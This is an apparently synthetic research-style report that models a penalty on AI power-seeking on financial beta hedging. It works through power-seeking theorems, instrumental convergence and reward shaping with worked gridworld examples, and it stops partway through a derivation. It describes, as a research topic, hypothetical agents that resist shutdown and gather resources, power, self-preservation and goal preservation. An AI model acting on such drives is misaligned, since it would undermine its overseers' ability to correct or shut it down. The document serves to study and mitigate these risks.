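# Making an AI's objective neutral to power: the analogy with beta hedging

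## Beta hedging and the corresponding question about AI goals

Beta hedging lets an investor bet on particular shares without also betting on the whole stock market. Share prices tend to rise and fall together, so an investor who buys shares in a promising company also gains when the market rises and loses when it falls. The investor can offset this with a second position that pays out when the market falls. The required size of that position depends on beta, which measures how strongly the shares respond to the market.

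An AI system with a goal will usually do better at it with more money, more computing capacity, wider access and less risk of shutdown, and this holds for a great many goals that otherwise have nothing in common. Power, meaning the ability to achieve many different goals, may therefore affect success at those goals roughly as the market affects the returns of many shares. If it does, a designer might be able to split an AI's objective into a part specific to its goal and a part that rewards power in general, and then subtract the second part. The system would still have reason to do its task, but no reason to gather more power than the task requires.

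No published work appears to develop the analogy into a usable objective for an AI system. Hedging and power-seeking have each been studied mathematically, but in separate literatures. The closest existing idea is the general one of penalising power. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) lists "power aversion" as a research area and suggests that some models could evaluate how much power others are gaining and help to penalise it, but it offers no counterpart to beta.

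### The market model

The usual starting point in finance is the single index model of the economist William Sharpe. It describes the return on a share over some period, such as a day or a month, as a sum:

return = alpha + beta × market return + residual

In *Single Index Model*, Zivot (2015) interprets the market return as reflecting news that matters to every company, such as a government report on unemployment, and beta as the share's sensitivity to that news. The residual reflects news about the one company, such as an earnings report or its chief executive's resignation. Alpha is the average return that the market does not account for. The model assumes that the residual is independent of the market and of every other share's residual, so two shares move together only because both respond to the market.

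A share's beta is the covariance of its return with the market's return, divided by the variance of the market's return. In Zivot's monthly data for 1998 to 2012, Boeing's covariance with the S&P 500 index is 0.00223 and the variance of the index is 0.00228, so Boeing's beta is about 0.98. The retailer Nordstrom has a beta of about 1.49. A portfolio's beta is the average of its shares' betas, weighted by the money in each, so a portfolio split equally between the two would have had a beta of a little over 1.2.

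A model with one common factor saves a great deal of work. 2,000 shares form almost two million pairs, each with its own covariance, but the single index model needs only a beta and a residual variance for each share, plus the variance of the market. Sharpe's *A Simplified Model for Portfolio Analysis* (1963) reported that a program built on this idea could analyse 2,000 securities for as little as 2% of the cost of standard methods, and that preliminary evidence showed very similar results. With a power factor, a designer would similarly need to work out only how each possible goal relates to power, rather than how it relates to every other goal.

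In a large portfolio of shares, the residuals tend to cancel because good news at one company offsets bad news at another. The market part remains because it is common to all the shares, so spreading money over many shares is not a substitute for a hedge.

### A hedge with numbers

To hedge a $1,000,000 portfolio with a beta of 1.2, an investor takes a short position of $1,200,000 in the index, which gains when the index falls and loses when it rises. Investors often do this by selling futures, contracts under which the two sides settle up each day as the index moves. *Hedging with E-mini S&P 500 Futures*, a guide from the exchange operator CME Group, uses beta as the hedge ratio, multiplying the portfolio's value by its beta to get the amount of the index to sell.

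Suppose the market falls 10%. The model predicts that the portfolio will fall 12%, a loss of $120,000. The short position gains 10% of $1,200,000, also $120,000, so the two cancel. If the investor chose the companies well and the portfolio fell only 10%, the shares would lose $100,000 and the short position would still gain $120,000. The investor would be ahead by $20,000, which is the part of the bet the investor wanted to keep. If the market rises instead, the short position loses what the shares gain from the rise.

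The calculation depends on having the right beta. If the true beta was 1.5, the same 10% fall costs the portfolio $150,000 while the short position still brings in $120,000. The investor loses $30,000, which is what an unhedged portfolio with a beta of 0.3 would have lost. In general, for a hedge ratio h, the variance of the hedged return is

(beta − h)² × market variance + residual variance

and this is smallest when h equals beta. Even then the residual variance remains, and it is usually the larger part: Zivot cites a rule of thumb of Sharpe's that the market explains about 30% of the variance of a typical share.

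Selling an equal dollar amount of the index would be easier to check than selling the right amount, but it would leave this portfolio with a beta of 0.2. Investors more often call a fund market neutral when its returns are uncorrelated with the market. Patton tested self-described market-neutral funds against this standard in *Are “Market Neutral” Hedge Funds Really Market Neutral?*, and about a quarter failed. A hedge also need not reduce beta to zero. O'Reilly's *Hedging Portfolio Risk* points out that an investor can use futures to reach any beta, and a designer might likewise want to reduce an AI's exposure to power without removing it.

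### What an agent can attain

Applying this to AI requires a few terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns to act from rewards. A toy example can introduce them. A tidying robot starts in the hall of a small building. It can enter a cupboard, whose door locks permanently behind it, or climb to a landing, from which it cannot go back down. From the landing it can enter a library, an office or a workshop, and it stays in whichever room it enters.

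Each place the robot can be in is a *state*, and each move is an *action*. Waiting in place is the *no-op*, the action of doing nothing, which often serves as the baseline for measuring what another action changed. A *reward* is a number attached to each state, and a reward function expresses a goal. The library goal, for example, gives 1 for every step the robot spends in the library and 0 for every step elsewhere. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state. The *discount rate* sets how much later rewards count. At a rate of 0.9, a reward one step away is worth 0.9 of the same reward now, and a reward two steps away is worth 0.81.

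*Attainable utility* is the expected discounted reward the agent would get for a given goal if it followed the best policy from a given state. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) calls it optimal value. For the library goal, it is 10 in the library (the infinite sum 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …), 9 on the landing one step away, 8.1 in the hall, and 0 in the cupboard, which the robot can never leave.

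The office, workshop and library goals have the same attainable utilities in the hall, on the landing and in the cupboard. A robot with any of these goals has the same reason to climb the stairs and keep out of the cupboard, even though the goals differ on everything that comes after. A fourth goal, tidying the cupboard, ranks the landing and the cupboard the other way round, with an attainable utility of 10 in the cupboard and 0 on the landing.

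### Why many goals might share a factor

Instrumental convergence is the claim that this pattern is common well beyond toy buildings. The computer scientist Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless something explicitly counteracts them. The usual example is a robot that values only chess, which has a reason to prevent its own shutdown because it can't play while it is off. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, applied similar reasoning to space, time, free energy and matter, since more of these helps with almost any goal. The philosopher Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the thesis its usual form, which is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things because those things would raise the chance of success for a wide range of final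 goals in a wide range of situations. Bostrom lists self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, better cognition, better technology and more resources.

If the thesis is right, the attainable utilities of many goals should rise together in states where the agent is safe and well supplied, and fall together where it is not, much like the shared movement in share prices that a market index summarises. Even modest goals may follow this pattern. Bostrom describes an agent that only has to make 32 paperclips. If it had nothing better to do and gave up nothing relevant by continuing, it could keep acquiring resources to recheck that it had made 32. But Bostrom allows that an agent without an easy way to acquire resources, or one facing rivals of similar strength, may not find it worthwhile to gather more. So how much power helps with a goal depends on the agent's circumstances as well as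 on the goal.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates two claims that Bostrom's wording combines, the claim that certain things would help with many goals and the claim that many agents will actually pursue them. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but it does not follow that Thorstad would rob a bank, because Thorstad also cares about other people and the rule of law. The analogy with beta needs only the first claim, since exposure describes how a goal's prospects vary with power. The second claim affects whether the hedge is worth having, because an agent whose other values already keep it from grabbing power needs the hedge less.

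The other caution is that power may be harder to measure than a stock index. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but concludes that an agent's options cannot always be ranked by power without substantive information about its final goals. In the robot's building, the landing is better than the cupboard for three goals and worse for the fourth, so saying that it offers more power means deciding how much each goal counts. Turner and colleagues do this by averaging over a chosen distribution of goals. A stock index involves a similar choice, since someone has to decide which companies belong in it and with what weights, but the resulting index has an observable price.

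### Matching the two sides

| Investing | AI objective |
|---|---|
| Share | Goal |
| Trading day | State |
| Return on the share that day | Attainable utility for the goal in that state |
| Market return | Power factor, the part of attainable utility that rises and falls together across many goals |
| Beta | Power exposure, the average change in a goal's attainable utility per unit of the power factor |
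| Residual | What is left once the part predicted by power is gone |
| Short position in the index | Penalty on power |

We can use the robot example to put numbers in the middle rows, with the simple average of the values of its four goals as a stand-in for the power factor. That average rises by 4.25, from 2.5 in the cupboard to 6.75 on the landing. The library goal's value rises by 9 between the same two states, so its power exposure is 9 ÷ 4.25, or about 2.1. The cupboard goal's value falls by 10, giving it an exposure of about −2.4, like a share that does well when the market does badly. The four exposures average exactly 1, as does the weighted average of the betas of all the shares in an index.

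The analogy fails in at least two places. A small investor takes the market's return as given, whereas an agent influences the power factor by choosing which states to go to. This makes a faulty hedge more serious for the agent. The leftover beta of 0.3 cost the investor $30,000 when the market fell 10%, but the investor could not move the market to profit from the error. An agent with a leftover exposure of 0.3 gains from every step that raises its power, and a capable agent can look for such steps.

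The other difference is that a short position offsets gains and losses on the shares without affecting the companies, whereas a penalty works only by changing what the agent does. An investor who sells $2,000,000 of the index against the $1,000,000 portfolio has made a bad hedge, with a beta of −0.8, but the companies carry on as before. A penalty has no counterparty who pays out when power falls. Suppose the designers give the library robot a one-off penalty for stepping onto the landing, where its attainable utility is 9. With a penalty of 5, the robot still climbs the stairs, because the remaining 4 is more than the 0 it would get by waiting in the hall for ever. With a penalty of 10, it does best to stay in the hall, and the library stays untidy.

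## Whether different goals share a common power factor

In the robot's building, the simple average of four goals' attainable utilities stood in for the power factor. Turner and colleagues define a more careful average, which they call POWER. For a state s,

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*_R(s) − R(s)]

Here γ is the discount rate, R is a goal, R(s) is the reward R assigns to s, and V*_R(s) is the goal's attainable utility in s. E is the expectation over goals, an average weighted by each goal's probability.

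R(s) is subtracted because the agent collects that reward for being in s, whatever it does next, so it reflects no control over the future. The later rewards carry the weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ turns their weighted sum into a weighted average. Without this factor, the average over goals would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1. POWER is therefore the average reward per step that an agent could secure from the next step onwards if it drew a goal at random and pursued it as well as possible.

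Suppose a goal gives each of the building's four rooms an independent random reward, uniform between 0 and 1, and gives nothing in the hall or on the landing. In the cupboard the robot has only one lasting outcome, so its reward averages 1/2. With two lasting outcomes the robot takes the better one, and the larger of two uniform draws averages 2/3. With three, as on the landing, the average is 3/4. With n outcomes the average is n/(n + 1), so each additional outcome adds less than the one before, and the tenth adds less than 0.01.

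The hall gives access to all four rooms, but the three upstairs are two steps away. At a discount rate of 0.9, its POWER is about 0.743, slightly below the landing's 0.75, because the delay lowers POWER more than having the cupboard as a fourth option raises it. For a very patient robot, the delay hardly matters, and the hall's POWER approaches 4/5.

Turner and colleagues also prove that POWER is nearly the same in two states if an agent can move from either one to the other in a single step. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the difference is at most 1 − γ, or 0.01 at a discount rate of 0.99. Large changes in POWER come from steps that the agent can't quickly undo, such as entering the cupboard.

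### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Since POWER depends on which goals the average covers, a claim that one state offers more power than another has to account for every possible choice of goals. Turner and colleagues do this by reshuffling rewards. If a goal makes the cupboard better than the landing, swapping the rewards of the cupboard and the library produces a goal that makes the landing better. The landing now leads to a room with the cupboard's old, higher reward, while the cupboard has the library's old, lower one. Each goal that favours the cupboard is paired in this way with a different goal that favours the landing. Therefore, among all the ways of reassigning a goal's rewards to different places, the cupboard cannot be better more often than the landing.

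The general theorem covers any two states where the options at one include a relabelled copy of the options at the other. For any distribution of goals with bounded rewards, the state with more options has greater POWER than the other under at least as many reshufflings as it has less. This is what "most" means in the theorems. Similarly, under certain conditions, actions that keep more options open are optimal for at least as many reshufflings as actions that close them off.

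If an agent maximizes only its long-run average reward, its best policy depends on where it can end up for good. Optimal policies tend not to end in any one given final state, so they tend to avoid shutdown, which designers often model as a single final state. In Turner and colleagues' Pac-Man example, dying leads to one "game over" screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of lasting outcomes within reach. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal not to die immediately, even though few of them resemble the game's real score.

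These theorems assume optimal agents in fully observable worlds with a finite number of states. Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends them to "parametrically retargetable" decision-makers, which are procedures that someone can direct toward different outcomes by changing a parameter. Many training processes fit this description. The work also puts a lower bound on the tendency to seek power, and the bound rises with the amount of power at stake. Krakovna and Kramar's *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) considers agents that have learned some goal consistent with their training rewards. It finds that, under simplifying assumptions, such an agent is likely to avoid shutdown when it faces the choice in a new situation.

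All of this work counts goals or parameter settings. A hedge ratio depends on how much each goal gains from power and how closely those gains move together, and none of this work estimates either.

### Evidence that attainable utilities move together

There is little direct evidence on whether different goals share a common power factor. Turner and colleagues mention, in one sentence on related work, Turner's earlier speculation that a state's attainable utility correlates strongly across goals. They also cite Schaul and colleagues, who trained a system to learn regularities across the values of many goals. Such regularities suggest that some states are useful for many goals, but they could come from several factors at once, or from the layout of an environment, since neighbouring states tend to have similar values for almost any goal.

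Impact penalties provide some indirect evidence of a common power factor. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalises an agent for changing its ability to achieve auxiliary goals, which it isn't asked to pursue. Five auxiliary goals were enough in small gridworlds, and one was enough in SafeLife, a more complex environment based on Conway's Game of Life. One might expect the method to need many more, because designers can't foresee everything an agent might damage. Turner reports that even randomly generated goals, which carry no information about what the designers want, produce cautious and effective behaviour.

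If one random goal can stand in for many others, their attainable utilities probably rise and fall together, but it is hard to tell how closely. The penalty only has to discourage the kinds of damage that the experiments measured, and an action that wrecks a large part of an environment will change the attainable utility of almost any goal. A modest correlation might be enough for this, but a hedge that removes most of a goal's exposure to power would need a fairly high one.

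### Which goals belong in the index

Turner and colleagues point out that almost any state can look powerful under some distribution of goals. If the distribution contains only the goal of being in the shutdown state, the shutdown state has the most POWER possible.

Less contrived choices can also reverse a ranking. With independent random rewards in every room and a discount rate of 0.9, the landing had slightly more POWER than the hall, 0.75 against 0.743. If the goals are instead the original four, each rewarding a single room and all equally likely, the landing's POWER is still 0.75, but the hall's is 0.925. A robot that cares about only one room gets nothing if it can't reach that room, so keeping the cupboard available is well worth a step's delay. The cupboard matters less when every room has some reward, because the robot will usually find something good upstairs.

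Finance has a similar problem. In 1977 the economist Richard Roll pointed out that the market portfolio of asset pricing theory should contain every risky asset, including houses and people's future earnings, and that nobody can observe its return. Researchers who test the theory with a stock index are testing only whether that index has the right properties, and a different index could give every share a different beta.

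Roll's critique damages the theory more than it damages hedging. An investor who sells S&P 500 futures needs a beta against the S&P 500, which has a published price, not against everything people own. A designer could likewise choose a distribution of goals, state it, and hedge against the POWER it defines. The hedge would miss any kind of power that makes no difference to the chosen goals, and the agent might find and exploit that gap.

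The results also depend on how a model divides the world into states. Thorstad takes an environment from Turner and colleagues and replaces its shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of connected states where an agent does harmless things such as counting sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. Thorstad argues that either the threat from power-seeking agents has an easy fix, offering them Dreamland, or a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much alike and treat them as one. If so, counting states doesn't reveal much about shutdown either.

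The second option seems right for someone building a power index. If every state has its own independent reward, trivial differences are measured as options. Designers can avoid this by defining goals over features of the world that somebody might plausibly care about. If the library, office and workshop were identical in all such features, the landing would lead to only one kind of outcome, and its POWER would fall from 3/4 to 1/2, the same as the cupboard's.

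### Empowerment as an alternative index

Empowerment, a measure from information theory, seems to avoid having to choose goals. It is the maximum mutual information between an agent's actions and what the agent observes n steps later. Roughly, it measures how far the agent's choices can determine what it will see. In a deterministic world with discrete states, it is the logarithm of the number of different observations the agent can reach in n steps.

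In one step from the landing, the robot can move to any of three rooms or stay where it is, so it has four possibilities, or 2 bits. From the hall it has three, or about 1.6 bits, and from the cupboard it has one, or 0 bits. In two steps it can reach all six places from the hall, or about 2.6 bits, while the landing stays at 2 bits. The ranking of the hall and the landing therefore depends on the horizon n, much as their ranking by POWER depended on the discount rate.

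Turner and colleagues object that this horizon is arbitrary. In one of their examples, empowerment depends on whether the horizon n is even or odd, so it never converges to a long-run value. In another, two states have equal empowerment at every horizon, although only one of them lets an agent choose an intermediate outcome and a later outcome independently. They acknowledge that a modified version of empowerment might handle these cases.

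Empowerment also doesn't really avoid the question of which goals count. It gives equal weight to all observations the agent can tell apart, so standing on the landing counts as much as reaching the library. That may be reasonable when nobody knows what an agent will want. Empowerment would be useful for a hedge only if it tracked attainable utilities well, and designers would have to check that against a set of goals anyway.

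### One kind of power or several

There may also be more than one kind of power to measure. Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* describes an agent's position by the set of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. The paper proves that no complete ranking of positions can predict which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose.

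The proof uses a choice between two positions, shown here with ten possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving each of the others with a chance of 1/12. An easy-to-please agent, which is happy with every outcome except one, is certain to succeed in the first position and has a 1/12 chance of failing in the second, so it should choose the first. A hard-to-please agent, which wants only one outcome, has a 1/9 chance of success in the first position and a 1/4 chance in the second, so it should choose the second. This is true whichever outcome each agent cares about.

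The ability to prevent bad outcomes and the ability to secure excellent ones may be separate factors. If real goals divide along these lines, a single index of power will fit both groups badly. A designer might then need two power terms, each with its own hedge ratio, as an investor might hedge separately against interest rates and the oil price.

If one position lets an agent shift the probabilities of outcomes further in every direction than another does, the agent will do better there whatever its goal, unless it is indifferent between all outcomes. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing capacity come close to having this effect, though most real choices involve giving up some possibilities to get others. The clearest case is near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Almost any agent would want it, unless its prospects were already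 very good or getting that power required a very large sacrifice.

This suggests that a common factor would be strongest for an agent with a real chance of overwhelming power, and weaker for an agent with many rivals, for which gaining power is risky and rules out other things it might want. If so, the factor would be easiest to identify in the situations that cause the most concern. However, Tarsney's results mostly concern which position an agent would choose, not how much it would gain.

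### Objections to the step from power to behaviour

Even with an agreed measure, an action that leads to more POWER need not be the best action for most goals. Turner and colleagues prove this with a small example in which one action leads to a state with POWER of 3/4 and another leads to a state with POWER of 2/3. The first state gives access to three lasting outcomes and the second to only two of them. Going through the first state is a detour for goals that do best at one of those two, so the first action is optimal for only a third of goals and the second for two thirds.

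The two measures disagree because POWER averages the size of the gains, whereas the other figure counts how many goals gain. A very patient agent loses almost nothing by taking the detour, but may gain a lot if its goal needs the third outcome. The average matters more for a hedge, just as beta depends on how far a share moves with the market and not on how many shares rise.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow questions the link between power and behaviour more broadly. He imagines a superintelligent agent with randomly selected desires and asks which choices it would be more likely to make. He finds that it would favour choices that leave less to chance, those that preserve its current desires and those that allow more choices later. He finds no general tendency to gather resources or to survive.

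An option that gives an agent more choices later can also lower its chance of survival. Suppose an agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one in six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Most of the available plans involve playing at least once, so an agent with random desires is more likely to play than to take the safe option at the start.

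Part of Gallow's case is a proof that, for any two complete plans, random desires are equally likely to favour either one. In the comments on Gallow's draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, a reader objected that this is the wrong comparison. Any two plans may be equally likely to be favoured even if nearly all of the best plans begin with the same step, such as improving the agent's technology. In the robot's building, for example, any two rooms are equally likely to be the better one if rewards are random and independent. But three of the four rooms are upstairs, so a patient robot would go upstairs first under about three quarters of goals.

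The reader's point seems correct and is close to what Turner and colleagues prove. Gallow had already granted in the same exchange that plans that begin by gaining power are more numerous, but thought they were also less predictable, and had no view on which effect would be larger in a realistic case.

Gallow also doubts that anyone has defined power in a useful way. If power means the ability to pursue one's own ends without any downside, it is valuable by definition, but it differs for each agent. If it means having more options, it isn't always valuable, since extra options take time to consider and may make others resentful. POWER avoids the first problem by averaging over many goals. It avoids the second only if the model of the environment includes these downsides, which simple models usually leave out.

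Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that the theorems make almost no assumptions about the people who design AI systems. Most reshufflings of a sensible reward function are goals that no designer would choose, so counting them shows at most that designers need to use some judgement. In a later example, Thorstad assigns a value of 1 to helping an old lady across the street and −100 to robbing her. A reshuffling swaps these values, but Thorstad could not easily have turned out to hold the swapped ones. Adding blackmail and murder as options creates many more bad reshufflings without making any of them much more likely.

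Turner and colleagues partly accept this, since they say that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They reply that it may still be hard to find one that gives the agent no harmful incentive to seek power. Thorstad's objection seems to weaken the inference from "most reward functions" to what an actual AI system will do. It matters less for a hedge, because the designer already has a particular goal and needs to know how that goal's prospects vary with power. But it suggests filling the index with goals that people might really give to an AI instead of arbitrary reshufflings.

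### What a hedge needs from the factor

A designer would need an index of power that reflects the agent's abilities as well as its surroundings. POWER in its basic form assumes that the agent acts optimally. Turner and colleagues note that some policy always picks the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to conclude that everyone has the power to win the lottery, so they also define a version that uses only the policies an agent is able to find. Suppose there are five lasting outcomes with uniform random rewards, and the agent knows how to reach three of them. Its POWER is then 3/4, compared with 5/6 for an optimal agent and 1/2 for one that can only act at random.

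The factor would also have to explain much of the variation in attainable utility across the states the agent is likely to visit. A theorem about most goals can hold even when the factor does not explain much of this variation. Three of the robot's four single-room goals have a higher attainable utility on the landing than in the cupboard, as the theorems would lead one to expect. The library and office goals have identical values across the hall, the landing and the cupboard, so their correlation is 1. Including the three upstairs rooms lowers the correlation to about 0.2, because a robot that has entered the library has fully achieved one goal and can no longer achieve the other. Across the same six places, the correlation between the cupboard and library goals is about −0.1. In this building, three of the goals share a strong factor before the robot makes its main choices, but very little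 once it has settled in a room.

A strong factor could also exist where the theorems don't imply one. A company might use AI agents for a few hundred tasks, all of which go better with more computing capacity. The attainable utilities of those tasks could move closely together even if most reshufflings of their rewards showed no such pattern. To find out, the company would need to estimate how well its agents could do at each task from a range of situations, and then check how much of the variation a single index explains.

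## Splitting a goal's value and subtracting the power part

The regression that gives a share its beta can also divide a goal's attainable utility into a power part and a residual, provided both quantities are on the same scale. POWER, the index from Turner and colleagues, is an average reward per step, so the goal's attainable utility V*_R needs the same conversion:

V_R(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × [V*_R(s) − R(s)]

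POWER(s) is the average of V_R(s) over all the goals in the index. The split is then

V_R(s) = a + b × POWER(s) + e(s), where b = Cov(V_R, POWER)/Var(POWER)

The covariance and variance are calculated across states, just as they are calculated across months for a share. The slope b is the goal's power exposure, e(s) is its residual in state s, and a is a constant. By construction, the residual averages zero across states and is uncorrelated with POWER.

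Exposures average 1 over the goals that define the index. A goal's exposure is Cov(V_R, POWER) / Var(POWER). The average of the numerator over goals is the covariance of the average V_R with POWER. Since the average V_R is POWER, this covariance equals Var(POWER), and the average exposure is 1. The residuals also average zero over goals in every state.

*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) uses the fact that average attainable utility in a state equals γ/(1 − γ) × POWER plus the average reward there. At a discount rate of 0.9, the multiplier is 9. If the average reward is the same in every state, exposures calculated without converting attainable utilities to the scale of POWER therefore average 9 instead of 1.

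The residuals of different goals need not be independent, unlike those in Sharpe's model. Two goals could both do well in states where bad outcomes are easy to rule out, and their residuals would then move together even with POWER removed.

### Two goals in a building with three wings

This example is original to this report. A robot stands in an atrium with doors to three wings, which contain one, two and three rooms. Every door locks behind the robot, so it chooses a wing, then a room, and stays there for good. Only the rooms give reward. If the index consists of goals that give each room an independent reward, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, POWER at the entrances to the three wings is 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4, respectively.

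For example, the best rooms in the three wings give 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 per step under goal A, and 0.6, 0.7 and 0.71 under goal B.

| Wing | POWER | Goal A: value | Goal A: residual | Goal B: value | Goal B: residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One room | 0.500 | 0.60 | 0.021 | 0.60 | −0.006 |
| Two rooms | 0.667 | 0.70 | −0.064 | 0.70 | 0.017 |
| Three rooms | 0.750 | 0.90 | 0.043 | 0.71 | −0.011 |

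The variance of POWER across the three wings is 0.0108. Goal A's covariance with POWER is 0.0120, so its exposure is about 1.11. Goal B's covariance is 0.0050, so its exposure is about 0.46.

Without a hedge, the robot goes to the three-room wing for either goal. A hedged robot subtracts b × POWER and goes where the remainder is largest, which is also where the residual is largest. For goal B, it switches to the two-room wing, because the third room adds only 0.01 per step and the hedge subtracts about 0.04 (0.46 × 1/12) for the extra POWER. For goal A, the third room adds 0.2 and the hedge subtracts about 0.09, so the robot still chooses the three-room wing, which has the most POWER.

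Zero average exposure therefore doesn't guarantee that the robot avoids power. The regression removes the straight-line relationship between a goal's value and POWER across all three wings, but the robot picks the single wing with the highest residual, which may be the one with the most power. An investor with a beta of zero can also gain on a day when the market rises, but can't choose the day as the robot chooses the wing.

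### Choosing weights for the states

Zivot's regressions weight each month equally, which is natural because every month happens once. But an agent may pass through some states constantly and others never, so a designer has to decide how much weight to give each state.

This choice of weights can reverse the result. Goal A's value rises by 0.6 per unit of POWER between the one-room and two-room wings, and by 2.4 per unit between the two-room and three-room wings. Suppose the designer changes only the weights, giving the one-room wing 10% and the others 45% each, perhaps because the robot rarely went to the one-room wing during testing. Goal A's exposure rises from 1.11 to about 1.37. The hedged robot now goes to the one-room wing, the least powerful of the three, and earns 0.6 per step instead of 0.9.

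Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, meet the same difficulty when they split reward functions into two orthogonal parts. Their split requires a weight for every state and every transition. They deliberately keep these weights explicit because uniform weights don't solve the problem. In a continuous environment, what counts as uniform depends on the coordinates used to describe it.

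The designer could weight states by how often the agent visits them, but the hedge changes where the agent goes, so an exposure estimated from an unhedged agent may be wrong for the hedged one. Because the hedge is meant to influence decisions, it may be better to give weight to the states the agent has to choose between.

### Hedging many goals at once

The three wings also show how much of the variation in value is common to all goals. With independent uniform rewards in the six rooms, the variance of a goal's value across the wings averages 0.05. The variance of POWER is 0.0108, so the common part accounts for about 22% of the total. That is a little below the market's share of a typical stock's variance, which is 30% by Sharpe's rule of thumb.

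If each goal has its own exposure, the power part explains more of the variance, about 65% on average. But most of the improvement has little to do with power, because a straight line fitted to only three states fits almost any set of values fairly well. It would explain about half the variance of pure noise.

The exposures themselves vary widely. They average 1, but about 27% of the goals have a negative exposure, including every goal whose best room is in the one-room wing. For these goals, subtracting b × POWER means adding a reward for power. The effect on the robot's choices is large:

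| Hedge ratio | One-room wing | Two-room wing | Three-room wing | Average POWER of chosen wing | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedge | 17% | 33% | 50% | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| Each goal's own b | 0% | 53% | 47% | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Own b, but only if positive | 17% | 48% | 35% | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| 1 for every goal | 38% | 34% | 28% | 0.63 | 0.83 |

Hedging every goal by its own exposure makes the robot choose more power on average, and earn less, than not hedging at all. Part of the explanation is specific to this building. Three residuals that average zero and are uncorrelated with POWER must be in the proportions 1 : −3 : 2, or the same with the signs reversed, so the one-room wing can never have the highest residual. With more states, the residuals would be less constrained.

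The problem with negative exposures is not limited to this example. An investor who wants no market exposure in either direction buys the index to offset a share with a negative beta. But a designer who worries about AI systems gaining power has no reason to push a system towards power merely because its goal is easier to achieve without power. Leaving negative exposures alone is therefore sensible, although in this example it brings average POWER only slightly below the unhedged level.

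A flat ratio of 1 lowers power the most, even though it leaves out the differences between goals that beta is supposed to capture. It applies the same penalty for power to every goal, so the incentive is always towards less power. Fitting b to the goal is meant instead to make the remaining value uncorrelated with power. A designer choosing a hedge ratio has to decide which aim matters more.

### Turning the split into a reward

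So far the hedge has adjusted the values of states. Designers usually train a reinforcement learning system on rewards, however, and let it work out the values. A natural approach is to charge the agent, at each step from a state s to the next state s′, for the increase in POWER, after discounting the later state by one step:

hedged reward = R − b × [γ × POWER(s′) − POWER(s)]

This doesn't change the optimal policy. Over a whole run, the POWER of each state the agent reaches is added on arrival and subtracted on departure, with equal discounts, so these terms cancel. Only the starting state's POWER remains, and the charges add up to −b × POWER(s₀). The agent can't change where it started, so every policy gains the same constant.

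The robot's original building shows how the cancellation works. At a discount rate of 0.9, POWER is 0.743 in the hall, 0.75 on the landing and 0.5 in any room, including the cupboard. With b set to 1, a robot going to the library receives 0.068 for the step to the landing, 0.30 for entering the library and 0.05 for every step after that, which gives a discounted total of 0.743. If it enters the cupboard instead, it receives 0.293 and then 0.05 per step. If it waits in the hall forever, it receives 0.0743 per step. The discounted total is 0.743 in both of these cases too. The formula penalises the robot for acquiring power but then rewards it a little on every step for holding power, and these rewards exactly offset the penalty.

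Ng, Harada and Russell proved the general result in 1999. Reinforcement learning researchers call the method potential-based shaping and use it to speed up learning by adding hints to a reward without altering the task. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) gives the theorem with its converse. If a designer knows nothing about how an environment works, only a potential-based term is certain to preserve the optimal policies, apart from a rescaling of the reward. Jenner and colleagues show that the converse still holds when the designer knows that many transitions are impossible, as in a gridworld where an agent can't jump between distant squares. It requires only that wherever two next states are possible, different actions could lead to them.

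The theorem guarantees that shaping never changes the optimal policy, which makes shaping safe for most of its users. It is an obstacle for a power hedge, which has to change the optimal policy to have any effect. Jenner and colleagues compare shaping to a conservative force in physics, such as gravity, where the energy needed for a trip depends only on its endpoints. A working hedge has to be more like friction, where the total also depends on the route.

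Re-estimating POWER during training does not avoid the result. Bahrpeyma describes how Devlin and Kudenko extended it to potentials that change over time. The sum still telescopes if each charge uses the current estimate for the state the agent leaves and the next estimate for the state it enters. If a designer later recalculates only the term for the state entered in a stored charge, the terms no longer cancel, but the resulting incentives have no particular connection with power.

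The discounted subtraction could appear to work in two situations. The first is an episode with a fixed end. The last penalty has no later bonus to cancel it, so the agent is penalized for the power it holds at the end. It could still hold as much power as it liked until then and give it up on the final step. Setting POWER to zero at the end of the episode, as is usual, removes even this penalty.

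The other is incomplete training. Bahrpeyma cites a proof by Wiewiora that, in simple tabular learning, shaping is equivalent to giving the learner different initial estimates of value. Here the learner would start by underrating powerful states by b × POWER and gradually correct this. An agent evaluated partway through training might therefore avoid power, although further training would remove this tendency.

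### Charging for power by the step

Leaving out the discount gives a charge of λ × [POWER(s′) − POWER(s)] for each step, where λ is the hedge ratio. This is also what a designer gets by comparing an action with doing nothing, if power stays the same when the agent does nothing. The small difference from the earlier formula is enough to affect behaviour. The following derivation is original, but uses only the shaping theorem and some algebra:

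POWER(s′) − POWER(s) = (1/γ) × [γ × POWER(s′) − POWER(s)] + (1 − γ)/γ × POWER(s)

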